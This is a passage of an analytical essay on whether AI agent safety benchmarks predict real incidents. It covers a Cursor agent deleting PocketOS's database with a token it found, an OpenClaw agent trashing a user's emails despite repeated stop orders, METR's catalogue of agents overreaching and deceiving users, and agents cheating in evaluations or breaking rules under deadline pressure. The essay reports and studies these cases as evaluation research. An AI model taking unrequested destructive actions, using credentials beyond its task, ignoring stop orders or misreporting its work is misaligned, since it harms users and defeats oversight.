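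Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, then carried out the deletion immediately, without asking for confirmation. The same deletion in Railway's web dashboard would have waited 48 hours, during which a user could undo it. Railway's staff knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only dashboard deletions.

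The accounts differ most on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so one request deleted everything. The newest copy he could restore, he wrote, was three months old. He spent a day helping car rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the request had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days.

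Records that nobody updated after the recovery still make the loss look permanent. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident register, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the recovery. The 30-hour figure seems to be a misreading of Crane, who was counting how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By the time he posted, he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, though with gaps in their records.

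Neither Crane nor Railway is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and blames Cursor and Railway, and Railway has customers to reassure. But they agree that the agent deleted the volume on its own initiative, using a token it had found on the user's machine, in one request that Railway's API executed immediately. Their agreement is the best evidence in the case, much better than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

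The model made serious mistakes. It took a destructive action that nobody had requested, used a credential intended for something else, and didn't find out what the volume contained. The token also had far too many permissions, the API had no undo, and the backup arrangement failed at the same moment. Computing reports that many users on X partly blamed PocketOS for trusting an agent with critical work. The incident would not have happened if the model had stopped to ask about the credential mismatch, and it would have been minor if Railway had delayed the action by 48 hours.

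Railway has since added that delay. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026), from 1 May, announced that users can now undo a deletion made through the API for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. If Claude Opus 4.6 sent the same request today, the customer could undo the deletion. Incidents of this kind can therefore become rarer without any change in the model, so a falling number of incidents is as hard to interpret as a rising one.

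Crane also quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who wrote that this shouldn't be possible and that "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes continuous testing of the Railway Agent, the company's own assistant, which must present destructive changes to the user for review. If Cooper meant those tests, they could not have caught the problem, because the request came from another company's agent, which called the API directly.

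### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Both agents wrote apologies, which the press emphasized. Replit's agent said it had panicked in response to empty queries and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it listed the principles it had violated. Crane treats this answer as the agent's testimony "on the record".

An agent's explanation of what it did wrong is weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. The conversation already contains the command, the result, the standing rules and a user who wants to know what went wrong. An apology that matches the rules to the damage is a natural continuation, whatever led the model to issue the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and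 adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to produce what will please the user. An agent is likely to agree with an angry user who believes it broke the rules.

When an agent confesses, its statements about what happened can be useful because anyone with the logs can check them. For example, someone could check the Replit agent's mention of "empty queries" by looking for database queries that returned nothing just before the deletion. Statements about motive are much weaker evidence. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which may be true but may equally be a plausible story the model composed afterward. What the agent wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include anything from then. Replit's agent also wrongly said that rollback wouldn't work, which is a reason to be careful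 with its uncheckable claim to have panicked.

The PocketOS confession is also weaker evidence of rule-breaking than it first appears. The agent quoted a rule against destructive *git* commands that the user hasn't requested, and argued that deleting a database volume is far worse. That is a sensible moral judgement, but the quoted rule doesn't mention storage volumes or Railway's API. A reader classifying the incident can safely record overreach, because nobody asked for a deletion. It is less clear whether the agent also broke an explicit prohibition on this action, and the confession shouldn't be used to decide that.

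### A faulty script and a lost instruction

In some incidents, the agent may not have disobeyed anyone. In September 2026, a developer using Claude Code on Windows reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

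The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions instead of deleting them, and deleted files in the live project. According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 were the developer's working files. The script also damaged the folder where Git stores the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

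Deleting the old mirror was a reasonable way to carry out the request, so the model's error was a programming bug that a human might also have written. The model could have avoided the loss by checking for junctions or by listing the files before deleting them. A sandbox could have kept the script away from the live project, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in one doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux layer. A remote backup would have let the developer recover the files. More training in asking permission might not have helped, because a developer who had just asked for a new mirror would probably have agreed to delete the old one.

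The evidence is thin because the press articles all rely on one person's Reddit post. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes that post as now deleted, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarizes the TechRadar article. Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss. The explanation is still probably right, because it is technically plausible and unusually precise.

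The other case happened in February 2026, when Summer Yue, then Meta's director of alignment, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent she ran on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots, which show the agent running commands to trash every inbox message from before a certain date except those on a list to keep. Yue sent increasingly urgent messages from her phone over about three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

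She attributes the deletions to the size of the inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but, as Willison quotes her, the agent lost it during compaction of the real one. If so, the model that deleted the emails may not have had the instruction, and the main failure was in how the harness preserved the user's rules. A harness that stored "ask before deleting" as a permission setting, outside the conversation, would not have lost it this way.

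Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, because those orders came after it. OpenClaw may have passed on new messages only after the current run of commands had ended, which would again be a fault of the harness. Or the model may have read them and continued, which would be much more worrying. Yue hadn't worked out the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every standing instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed something.

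The registers differ even on the outcome. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is more careful about who claims what, recording an attempt to delete them and presenting the cause as Yue's own account. With a full log of the session, including when each message reached the model, investigators could tell how much of this was the model's fault.

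### METR's catalogue of incidents

Single cases like these reach the public because someone was upset enough to post about them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more systematic collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR compiled it for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and adds new cases as it finds them. The collection lists 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention.

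| Where the incidents come from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Many of these incidents did not come from customers' use. The 18 from METR's evaluations happened in tests of what models can do, where the agents cheated on the task. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases occurred in real use. But 21 of the 24 come from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish when they release a model, so the users in most cases were presumably the developer or a few early testers. The July 2026 incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also arose during testing under reduced safeguards.

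The way the incidents were selected also makes it impossible to calculate rates. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating, and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search documents and kept every incident that was described in enough detail. Anthropic supplies 21 of the 24, which may well be because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than other developers do, so the table can't be used to rank developers. METR did leave out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour.

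METR grades each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, getting around a safeguard, or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user or discouraging them from looking into a false statement.

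Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, based on how hard it would have been for a human to achieve the same thing (for overreach) or how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably (for deception).

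This grading has some weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 graded seven incidents from its own system card, and it might be lenient towards them. The rule for overreach also mixes ability with disregard for limits. If two agents ignore the same boundary, the one that uses a more difficult exploit scores higher within the tier, even though it was no more willing to misbehave. Applying the word "knowingly" also requires judging what the agent had registered when it acted. METR has transcripts of its own evaluations, but it acknowledges that the public material about an incident is often very limited, which makes grading harder.

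The requirement also excludes some of the most damaging events. The script that followed the Windows junctions would not qualify, since nothing suggests the agent meant to touch the live files. Yue's case would qualify only if the model had received her messages or still had her original instruction. The PocketOS deletion fits overreach better, because the agent used a token it had no reason to think was meant for the task, but there was no obvious deception. Replit's false statement about rollback might have been deception or ignorance, and we can't tell which from the published account.

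Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. That conclusion applies only to incidents that somebody caught and disclosed. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or did not disclose.

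Overall, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. The PocketOS agent behaved similarly when it met an obstacle and deleted what seemed to be causing it. METR knows of no agent that took egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In reaching its view, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, which measure how inclined a model is to misbehave. ODCV-Bench is one such benchmark.

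## Checking whether the suites test what went wrong

A suite's score is relevant to an incident only if the suite tests situations like the one in which the agent failed. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker or malicious user, so the model could have resisted every injection in AgentDojo and still deleted the database. Matching an incident to a suite requires comparing five things: the kind of pressure on the agent, its tools and authority, the length of the run, the realism of the environment, and the information available to the grader. All but run length come from Li and colleagues' scheme for classifying suites. We add run length because some failures happen only in long sessions.

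### How to match an incident to a suite

It makes sense to start by comparing where the risk came from in the suite and in the incident, because if the sources differ, the suite usually doesn't test what went wrong. An attacker may have planted instructions in what the agent reads, the user may have asked for something harmful, or the agent may have gone wrong on its own during an ordinary task. A model can handle one of these well and another badly. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on malicious and harmless requests in the same harness. The model behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks where the user was openly malicious and in 85.7% of those where the request was harmless.

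The next comparison is of tools and authority. An agent that has only a calendar and a mailbox can't delete a production database, however careless it is. Authority also includes whatever the agent can reach by accident, such as through a password in a stray file. A suite with a short, fixed list of tools is unlikely to contain this kind of accidental access. By contrast, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) deliberately included many files unrelated to the task in their simulated code repository.

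Whether a suite tests what went wrong also depends on the harness it uses. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark with 128 cases and 14 combinations of model and harness, the safety ranking of the models changed markedly from one harness to another. In *REDAgentBench* (Chen et al., 2026), the same Qwen model took the harmful action in 69.9% of cases in one harness and 61.1% in another. If an incident happened in Cursor and the score comes from a researcher's own agent loop, the change of harness is enough to explain a difference of that size.

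Test runs are mostly short, so they can't reveal failures that appear only in much longer ones. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) puts the standard benchmarks at 10 to 20 steps. The scenarios in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) need an average of 2.09 rounds of tool calls. *RePolicy* (2026) reports that even ATBench, a collection of runs described as long, averages about nine turns and 3,950 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Li and colleagues cite work in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once the text they were processing passed 100,000 tokens, about 25 times ATBench's average.

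Test environments, from least to most realistic, include recorded logs, tools imitated by a language model, real software in an isolated container, and live systems. An imitation contains only the hazards its makers thought of. For example, a test whose file system has no Windows junctions can't detect a cleanup script that follows them into the wrong folder.

### What the grader can see

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a simple argument about what a grader will miss. Its researchers take a run they have verified as correct and make a copy with a fault in it, then show both to a judge. Over n such pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty copy and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct run. The judge's ability to tell them apart is

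Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n.

If the fault doesn't change the part of the run that the judge sees, the judge gets the same input twice and Δ is zero on average. So no judge that reads only the final answer, however good, can detect an agent that used someone else's credential and then finished the job properly.

Sources differ on how common this weakness is, so a reader has to check each suite for it. Liu, Guo and colleagues write in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that most safety benchmarks score only final outputs or end states. In Li and colleagues' coding of 40 suites, however, the largest group (16) judges individual actions.

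Graders who read the whole transcript still miss some harm. Chen and colleagues compared verdicts based on transcripts with the state of the files, mailboxes and accounts after the run. The transcript-based verdicts gave harm rates that were 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points too low. An agent's statements about the rules can also mislead a grader. In 17.9% of the confirmed harmful actions, the agent had stated the rule that applied and then broken it. All of these cases involved some kind of attack, so the figures may not hold for ordinary work, but a grader that trusts the agent's account would have the same problem in ordinary work.

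More evidence doesn't necessarily help a language model detect safety violations. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a model read full transcripts, including every tool call, and missed 12 of 27 violations. When it was also given the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. A simple program that compared each tool call's arguments with the rule caught the 12 missed violations.

Graders also differ in how they treat failed attempts. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within a stated scope when their goal gives them a reason to leave it. It counts an out-of-scope tool call as a violation even if the call returns an error. This is a sensible way to measure a model's inclinations, but it makes the score harder to compare with incidents, which people report because something broke.

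### Suites that give the agent an ordinary request

Most of the known incidents involve no attacker, so the most relevant suites are those with harmless users. An early one is ToolEmu, from 2023. According to Li and colleagues, when the agent issues a command, GPT-4 writes what the tool might have returned. Emulation took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox, so ToolEmu could cover 311 tools in 144 test cases. Even the safest agent made tool-related mistakes 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures as real risks; the rest were false alarms.

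OpenAgentSafety is much more realistic. Its 356 tasks run in containers with a real command line, file system, browser and Python interpreter. The tasks also use local copies of sites such as GitLab, and simulated colleagues can message the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues wrote 80 of the tasks by hand, had GPT-4o produce variations, and checked the results. In one task with a harmless user, GPT-4o tried to help by writing a secret API key into the codebase. In another, a script contains a hidden command that deletes files, and most of the models ran the script without reading it first.

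The often-quoted result, unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of tasks, covers only harmless requests. Over all kinds of request, the rates run from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both ranges exclude the 35–49% of runs in which the agent got stuck before reaching the risky part. If we count those runs, the overall range drops to about 30–41%. Baek and colleagues mark a safety criterion "NA" when the agent never reached the relevant step, so that agents that fail early don't look safe, and they report how often this happened.

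Li and colleagues cite the difference between the 50–86% and ToolEmu's 23.9% as evidence that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They may well be right, but this comparison can't show it because the models, tasks and graders all differ. ToolEmu's figure is also for the safest agent, while the 50–86% is a range across seven models.

OpenAgentSafety has two graders. GPT-4.1 reads what the agent thought and did and flags unsafe attempts, including unfinished ones. A program then checks the end state for actual damage. They give quite different pictures of progress:

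| Model | Unsafe, according to GPT-4.1 | Unsafe, according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |

Each newer model is at least slightly safer than its predecessor when GPT-4.1 does the scoring, but considerably more dangerous when the program does. A likely reason is that the newer models more often succeed at what they attempt, including unsafe actions. So even without overfitting, a developer could truthfully report an improvement on this suite while the agent's users saw more damage. GPT-4.1 is also too lenient. People who labelled 100 of GPT-4o's runs called 72% of them unsafe, twice as many as GPT-4.1 did.

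In March 2026, Jiang and Tang studied what happens when an ordinary task becomes impossible to do within the rules. In one scenario, the user had to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m. and a strict rule forbade flying. The agent looked up trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried some alternatives, and then booked a flight "as an exception". Without the signs of urgency, the agent faced the same conflict and correctly declined.

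Jiang and Tang measured the share of applicable rules the agent kept, averaged over the steps of a run. Under high pressure, this share fell from 0.711 to 0.545 for GPT-4o and from 0.692 to 0.468 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stating the rules more prominently did not prevent the drop. They conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, since its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. But the success rates of Gemini and both Qwen models fell along with their rule-keeping, so the high-pressure tasks may have been harder for those three.

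The study by Baek and colleagues, a joint project of the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, is smaller but closer to office work. Its 12 tasks, such as onboarding new employees and handling refunds, involve no attacker. None of the three agents tested was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks, and agents often mishandled data in tasks they completed successfully.

### Matching four kinds of incident

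The table compares four kinds of incident with the main suites. "Partly" means that the suite has the same kind of pressure or action as the incident, but differs in a way that could change the result.

| Incident | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | ToolEmu | OpenAgentSafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the wrong target | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Agent uses a credential it found | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
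| Agent loses an instruction in a long run | No | No | No | No | No |
| Injected text hijacks the agent | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |

These judgements rest on published descriptions of the suites, and someone who went through the task files might change a cell or two.

**Wrong target.** ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety both cover destructive mistakes during harmless tasks, but ToolEmu's tools are simulated, and OpenAgentSafety's examples mostly involve traps in a file or a request. Two other benchmarks test this kind of misjudgement more directly. In some Guardian Agent Bench scenarios, a search that should return one item returns three to five plausible ones, and the agent has to pick the right one or ask. However, the tool responses are simulated, and the score measures correctness, so deleting the wrong record counts the same as looking up the wrong one. EnvTrustBench tests whether agents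 draw a wrong conclusion from plausible evidence, such as an outdated log, and act on it. An agent makes much the same mistake when it deletes a storage volume because it assumes the volume belongs to a test system. Average failure rates on EnvTrustBench range from 55.3% to 96.7%, depending on the model and harness.

**Found credential.** ODCV-Bench applies similar pressure, but its agents typically cheat to reach a performance target, whereas the PocketOS agent was trying to get past a technical obstacle. OpenAgentSafety's credential tasks, at least in the published examples, involve leaking a secret rather than using one. ScopeBench seems to be the closest match, since it tests whether an agent pursuing a goal respects an explicit boundary. Baek and colleagues also check whether agents access systems or records outside the task. Neither test existed when Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's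 database in April, so the model's developer could not have fitted it to them.

**Lost instruction.** Nothing in the table resembles Summer Yue's case, in which the harness apparently dropped her instruction when it summarised a long session. Jiang and Tang extended some runs past 50 steps and found that agents kept fewer of the rules, but in those runs the model had to keep track of the rules in its own context, without a harness summarising them. A proper test would give the agent a rule, fill its context until the harness summarises the session, and then give the agent a chance to break the rule. The grader would have to record whether the summary included the rule, because if it didn't, the test would measure the harness more than the model.

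Some evidence suggests that it matters a great deal whether the rule is in view. Chen and colleagues replayed cases in which agents had done harm, adding a reminder of the specific rule, and the rate of confirmed violations fell by 74 percentage points. Adding irrelevant neutral text did not have this effect. These were also attack cases, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for an agent that has lost an instruction without being attacked.

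**Injected text.** The tests match these incidents well. If an agent with a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email, the pressure and the kind of action are the same as in the test. Only the harness and the wording of the attack remain to be compared. This is the only row where overfitting is a serious possible explanation from the start, and few of the well-known incidents belong in it.

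### What forty suites cover

The gaps in the table are typical of the field. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 suites that test how agents behave, published between April 2023 and March 2026:

| Feature | Number of suites, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Sandboxed environment | 34 |
| Real tools in containers, or live systems | 5 |
| Small, fixed set of tools | 26 |
| Open tools or autonomous planning | 13 |
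| Score for safety alone, with no measure of usefulness | 24 |
| Pressure from an attacker's text or a harmful user | 17 |
| Pressure from the task or its incentives | 8 |
| Test of losing safety instructions when context is summarised | 0 |
| Results validated against data on deployment incidents | 0 |

"Sandboxed" here means only that the setup is simpler than a container with real software in it, since containers are isolated too. The 24 suites that score only safety, including AgentHarm and InjecAgent, are harder to compare with incidents because an agent can score well on them by declining every task, and people don't deploy agents that do that.

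The zero in the last row is the most important number for judging a gap between scores and incidents. Validating a suite would require showing that models with worse scores cause more incidents for the same amount of use, and nobody had done this for any of the 40. So even where a suite covers the kind of incident that occurred, we can reasonably guess, but don't know, that a better score means fewer incidents.

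The survey's first author assigned the risk categories alone, and language models then checked them for errors. According to the survey, the resulting 99.1% agreement probably overstates how reliable the coding is. The survey is also somewhat out of date, because ScopeBench, HarnessRisk and *SABER*, a benchmark of how safely coding agents operate in project workspaces, all appeared after its search ended. These newer suites test behaviour closer to what happened in the incidents, but they can't show how much older models had improved on behaviour that nobody was measuring at the time.

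### Missing coverage and overfitting

Where a suite never sampled the behaviour, an incident shows missing coverage and says nothing about overfitting. Suppose one developer trained its model on AgentDojo's own test items and another had never heard of AgentDojo. Either model might delete the wrong storage volume while fixing a configuration error, and there is no obvious reason why the first should be more likely to. In terms of probability,

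P(deletion | fitted to AgentDojo) ≈ P(deletion | not fitted to AgentDojo),

so the deletion gives us no reason to favour one hypothesis over the other. One could object that a developer busy with AgentDojo had less time for destructive actions. That might be a fair criticism of its priorities, but it would apply equally if the work on injections had carried over perfectly to new attacks.

A stronger reply is that safety training should generalise to behaviour nobody sampled, since no developer can write a test for every way of losing a database. A model trained to be careful with actions it can't undo should be careful with storage volumes, junctions and email alike, and if it isn't, the training has failed.

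This seems right as a standard for safety training, but researchers have another name for failing to meet it, mismatched generalization, which means that the model's abilities extend to situations its safety training doesn't cover. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) traces the term to 2023 work on why jailbreaks succeed, which also named a second failure, competing objectives. Jiang and Tang's agents look more like a case of competing objectives, since they acknowledged the rule against flying but put the user's deadline ahead of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on OpenAgentSafety look like mismatched generalization, since the model had evidently learned to be wary of malicious users but this didn't make it careful with harmless ones.

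An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Each figure is an unsafe-action rate.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in the suite | 20% | 5% |
| Newly written injections | 20% | 6% |
| Ordinary tasks where the agent could delete the wrong thing | 10% | 10% |

The excess gain on the suite is 15 − 14 = 1 percentage point, so there is hardly any overfitting, but the training did not reduce wrong deletions. Someone who saw only the suite score and a series of deleted databases might well conclude, wrongly, that the developer had trained to the test. Holding back test items would not help this developer, who needs to train and test on destructive actions.

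Whether an incident suggests that a suite is overfitted depends on how broadly we define "the same kind of task". If the definition covers every unsafe thing an agent might do, every incident counts as a new task of that kind, and almost any suite will look overfitted. If it covers only injections in calendar entries, almost no incident will count. The most reasonable scope is probably that of the developer's own claim. If a developer presents an AgentDojo score as evidence that its agent is safe *in general*, database deletions by the agent count against that claim, but they don't show that the AgentDojo score is inflated.

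It is harder to judge a suite that only partly matches an incident. In both ODCV-Bench and the PocketOS deletion, an agent breaks a limit to get its task done, but it isn't obvious that a model that learned not to falsify a delivery log would also leave a stray API token alone. Evaluators can test this by writing new tasks that resemble the incident and running the old and new models on them. If the new model does better on both the suite and those tasks, the incident may just be one of the failures that remain.

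## Putting a score and a count of incidents on one scale

A model with a better score still fails sometimes, and how many of its failures become public depends on much more than the model. A benchmark suite measures a failure rate, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many runs produced them. Ten deleted databases might come from ten thousand agent runs, which would be an alarming rate, or from ten billion, which would be a remarkably low one. To compare a score with a count of incidents, we have to multiply the failure rate by the number of runs and by the probability that a failure leads to a public report.

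### From a rate to an expected count

For one kind of harm over one period, the expected number of public incidents is

I = N × h × p × u × r.

| Factor | Meaning | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of agent runs | The developer's usage records |
| h | Share of runs in which the harm was possible | Studies of what deployed agents can reach |
| p | Chance that the agent takes the unsafe action in such a run | A safety suite that matches the situation |
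| u | Chance that nothing stops or undoes the action | Logs from the harness and the hosting company |
| r | Chance that someone reports the harm publicly | Hardly anything |

The exposure is N × h. Each factor applies only to the cases that remain after the factors before it, so the formula holds even if the factors affect one another, as when users watch dangerous tasks more closely.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a shorter formula for chat models, in which expected failures equal the number of queries times the failure probability. It applies the formula to three definitions of failure: the narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds every other answer that isn't a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. Agents need the longer formula because a user, a permission setting or a backup can still prevent harm after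 the model makes a mistake.

A suite estimates only p, and only for situations like its own, so h has to refer to the same situations. Claude Opus 4.6 broke constraints in 12% of its runs on ODCV-Bench, but every run put the agent under pressure to reach a target. Multiplying 12% by all the runs in which an agent has a command line would predict far too many incidents. The right exposure is the much smaller number of runs with comparable pressure, and nobody has published that number.

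An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows how the count and the rate can move in opposite directions:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 200 million |
| Harm possible | 1% | 1% |
| Unsafe-action rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nothing stops it | 20% | 20% |
| Someone reports it | 10% | 10% |
| Expected public incidents | 2 | 4 |

The unsafe-action rate falls tenfold while runs grow twentyfold, so incidents double even though the model has improved. If users also became more relaxed about approvals and u rose to 40%, the expected count would be 8. Counts this small are too noisy to show even the direction of the change reliably: if incidents occur independently, there is about a 27% chance that the second year has no more reports than the first.

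### How much people use coding agents

Developers usually publish numbers of users rather than runs. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users, over six times the number when the desktop app came out in February. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and weekly users passed 8 million within days, according to Dong's report for a Chinese financial news site, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of the company's agents had grown 2.5-fold in one week. A cluster of incidents in those weeks would therefore be unsurprising even if the new model were as safe per run as the old one.

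Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), citing OpenAI's head of Codex, put the figure at 20 million by late August. But the July figure combined Codex with ChatGPT Work, a new agent mode for office tasks. The August figure may do the same, since Huxiu also cites internal data obtained by CNBC that put OpenAI's coding and work agents together at about 20 million. The growth from 5 to 20 million may therefore partly reflect a change in what OpenAI counts. TickerTrends, an outside tracker, estimated that Codex grew by only 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August. OpenAI's own milestones show much faster growth, from 10 million in July to 20 million in August, though the tracker may measure something else.

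Even accurate user counts would understate the growth in exposure, because each user now delegates more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex usage from inside OpenAI. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once. The share of individual users who submitted a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about six months. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June as in the previous November.

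Some of this activity carries little risk. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an external tool, so in the rest the agent only wrote text. But a count of Codex users leaves out the 21.9% of ordinary ChatGPT turns that also used a tool. Johnston and colleagues suggest tracking running time, task complexity and parallel use instead of numbers of users.

The user base of Anthropic's Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

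Nearly all these figures come from the companies that sell the agents. Constantin (2026) points this out about the OpenAI study in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*. These companies have a commercial reason to report strong growth. A large N also makes any given number of incidents look less serious, so readers should be careful about using a promotional figure as the denominator of a safety estimate.

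### How often harm is possible, and what stops it

The best public evidence on h and u is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Using 0.8% as h would be a mistake because it is a rate per tool call, and a run can contain many calls. If runs made 50 calls each, and every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of runs would include at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower because irreversible actions must be concentrated in certain kinds of work. The figure also leaves out irreversible actions that agents could have taken but didn't. An agent that holds a token for a production database and never deletes anything adds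 nothing to the 0.8%, but it could still cause an accident like the one at PocketOS.

As for u, 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic found in manual checks that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, so the true figures may be lower. Anthropic also can't see everything its customers build, and some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests rather than real work.

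These figures show whether a safeguard existed, but u depends on whether it worked. The developer who lost 29 worktrees had an approval prompt but had stopped reading it. People also supervise complex tasks less. Some human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. If agents can also do the most damage on complex tasks, an average over all calls underestimates u.

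Experience with Claude Code changes how people supervise it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. Monitoring may work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. So for sudden destructive actions, u probably rises as users gain experience and falls when many cautious beginners join, even if the model stays the same.

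### What a perfect score hides

Incidents and scores can also seem to conflict because a suite is too small to detect the failures that make the news. Suppose the true unsafe-action rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so after a perfect score its upper limit is the p for which this chance equals 0.025:

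p_max = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

With no failures in 50 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7.1%, so one of the ten models with perfect InjecAgent scores could be a thousand times safer than another. Even passing all 629 AgentDojo cases would only lower the limit to about 0.6%.

For small rates, the number of clean runs needed is about 3.7 divided by the rate. The last column shows what each rate would mean for an agent with a million exposed runs a day.

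| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Unsafe actions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 50 | 70,000 |
| 1% | 370 | 10,000 |
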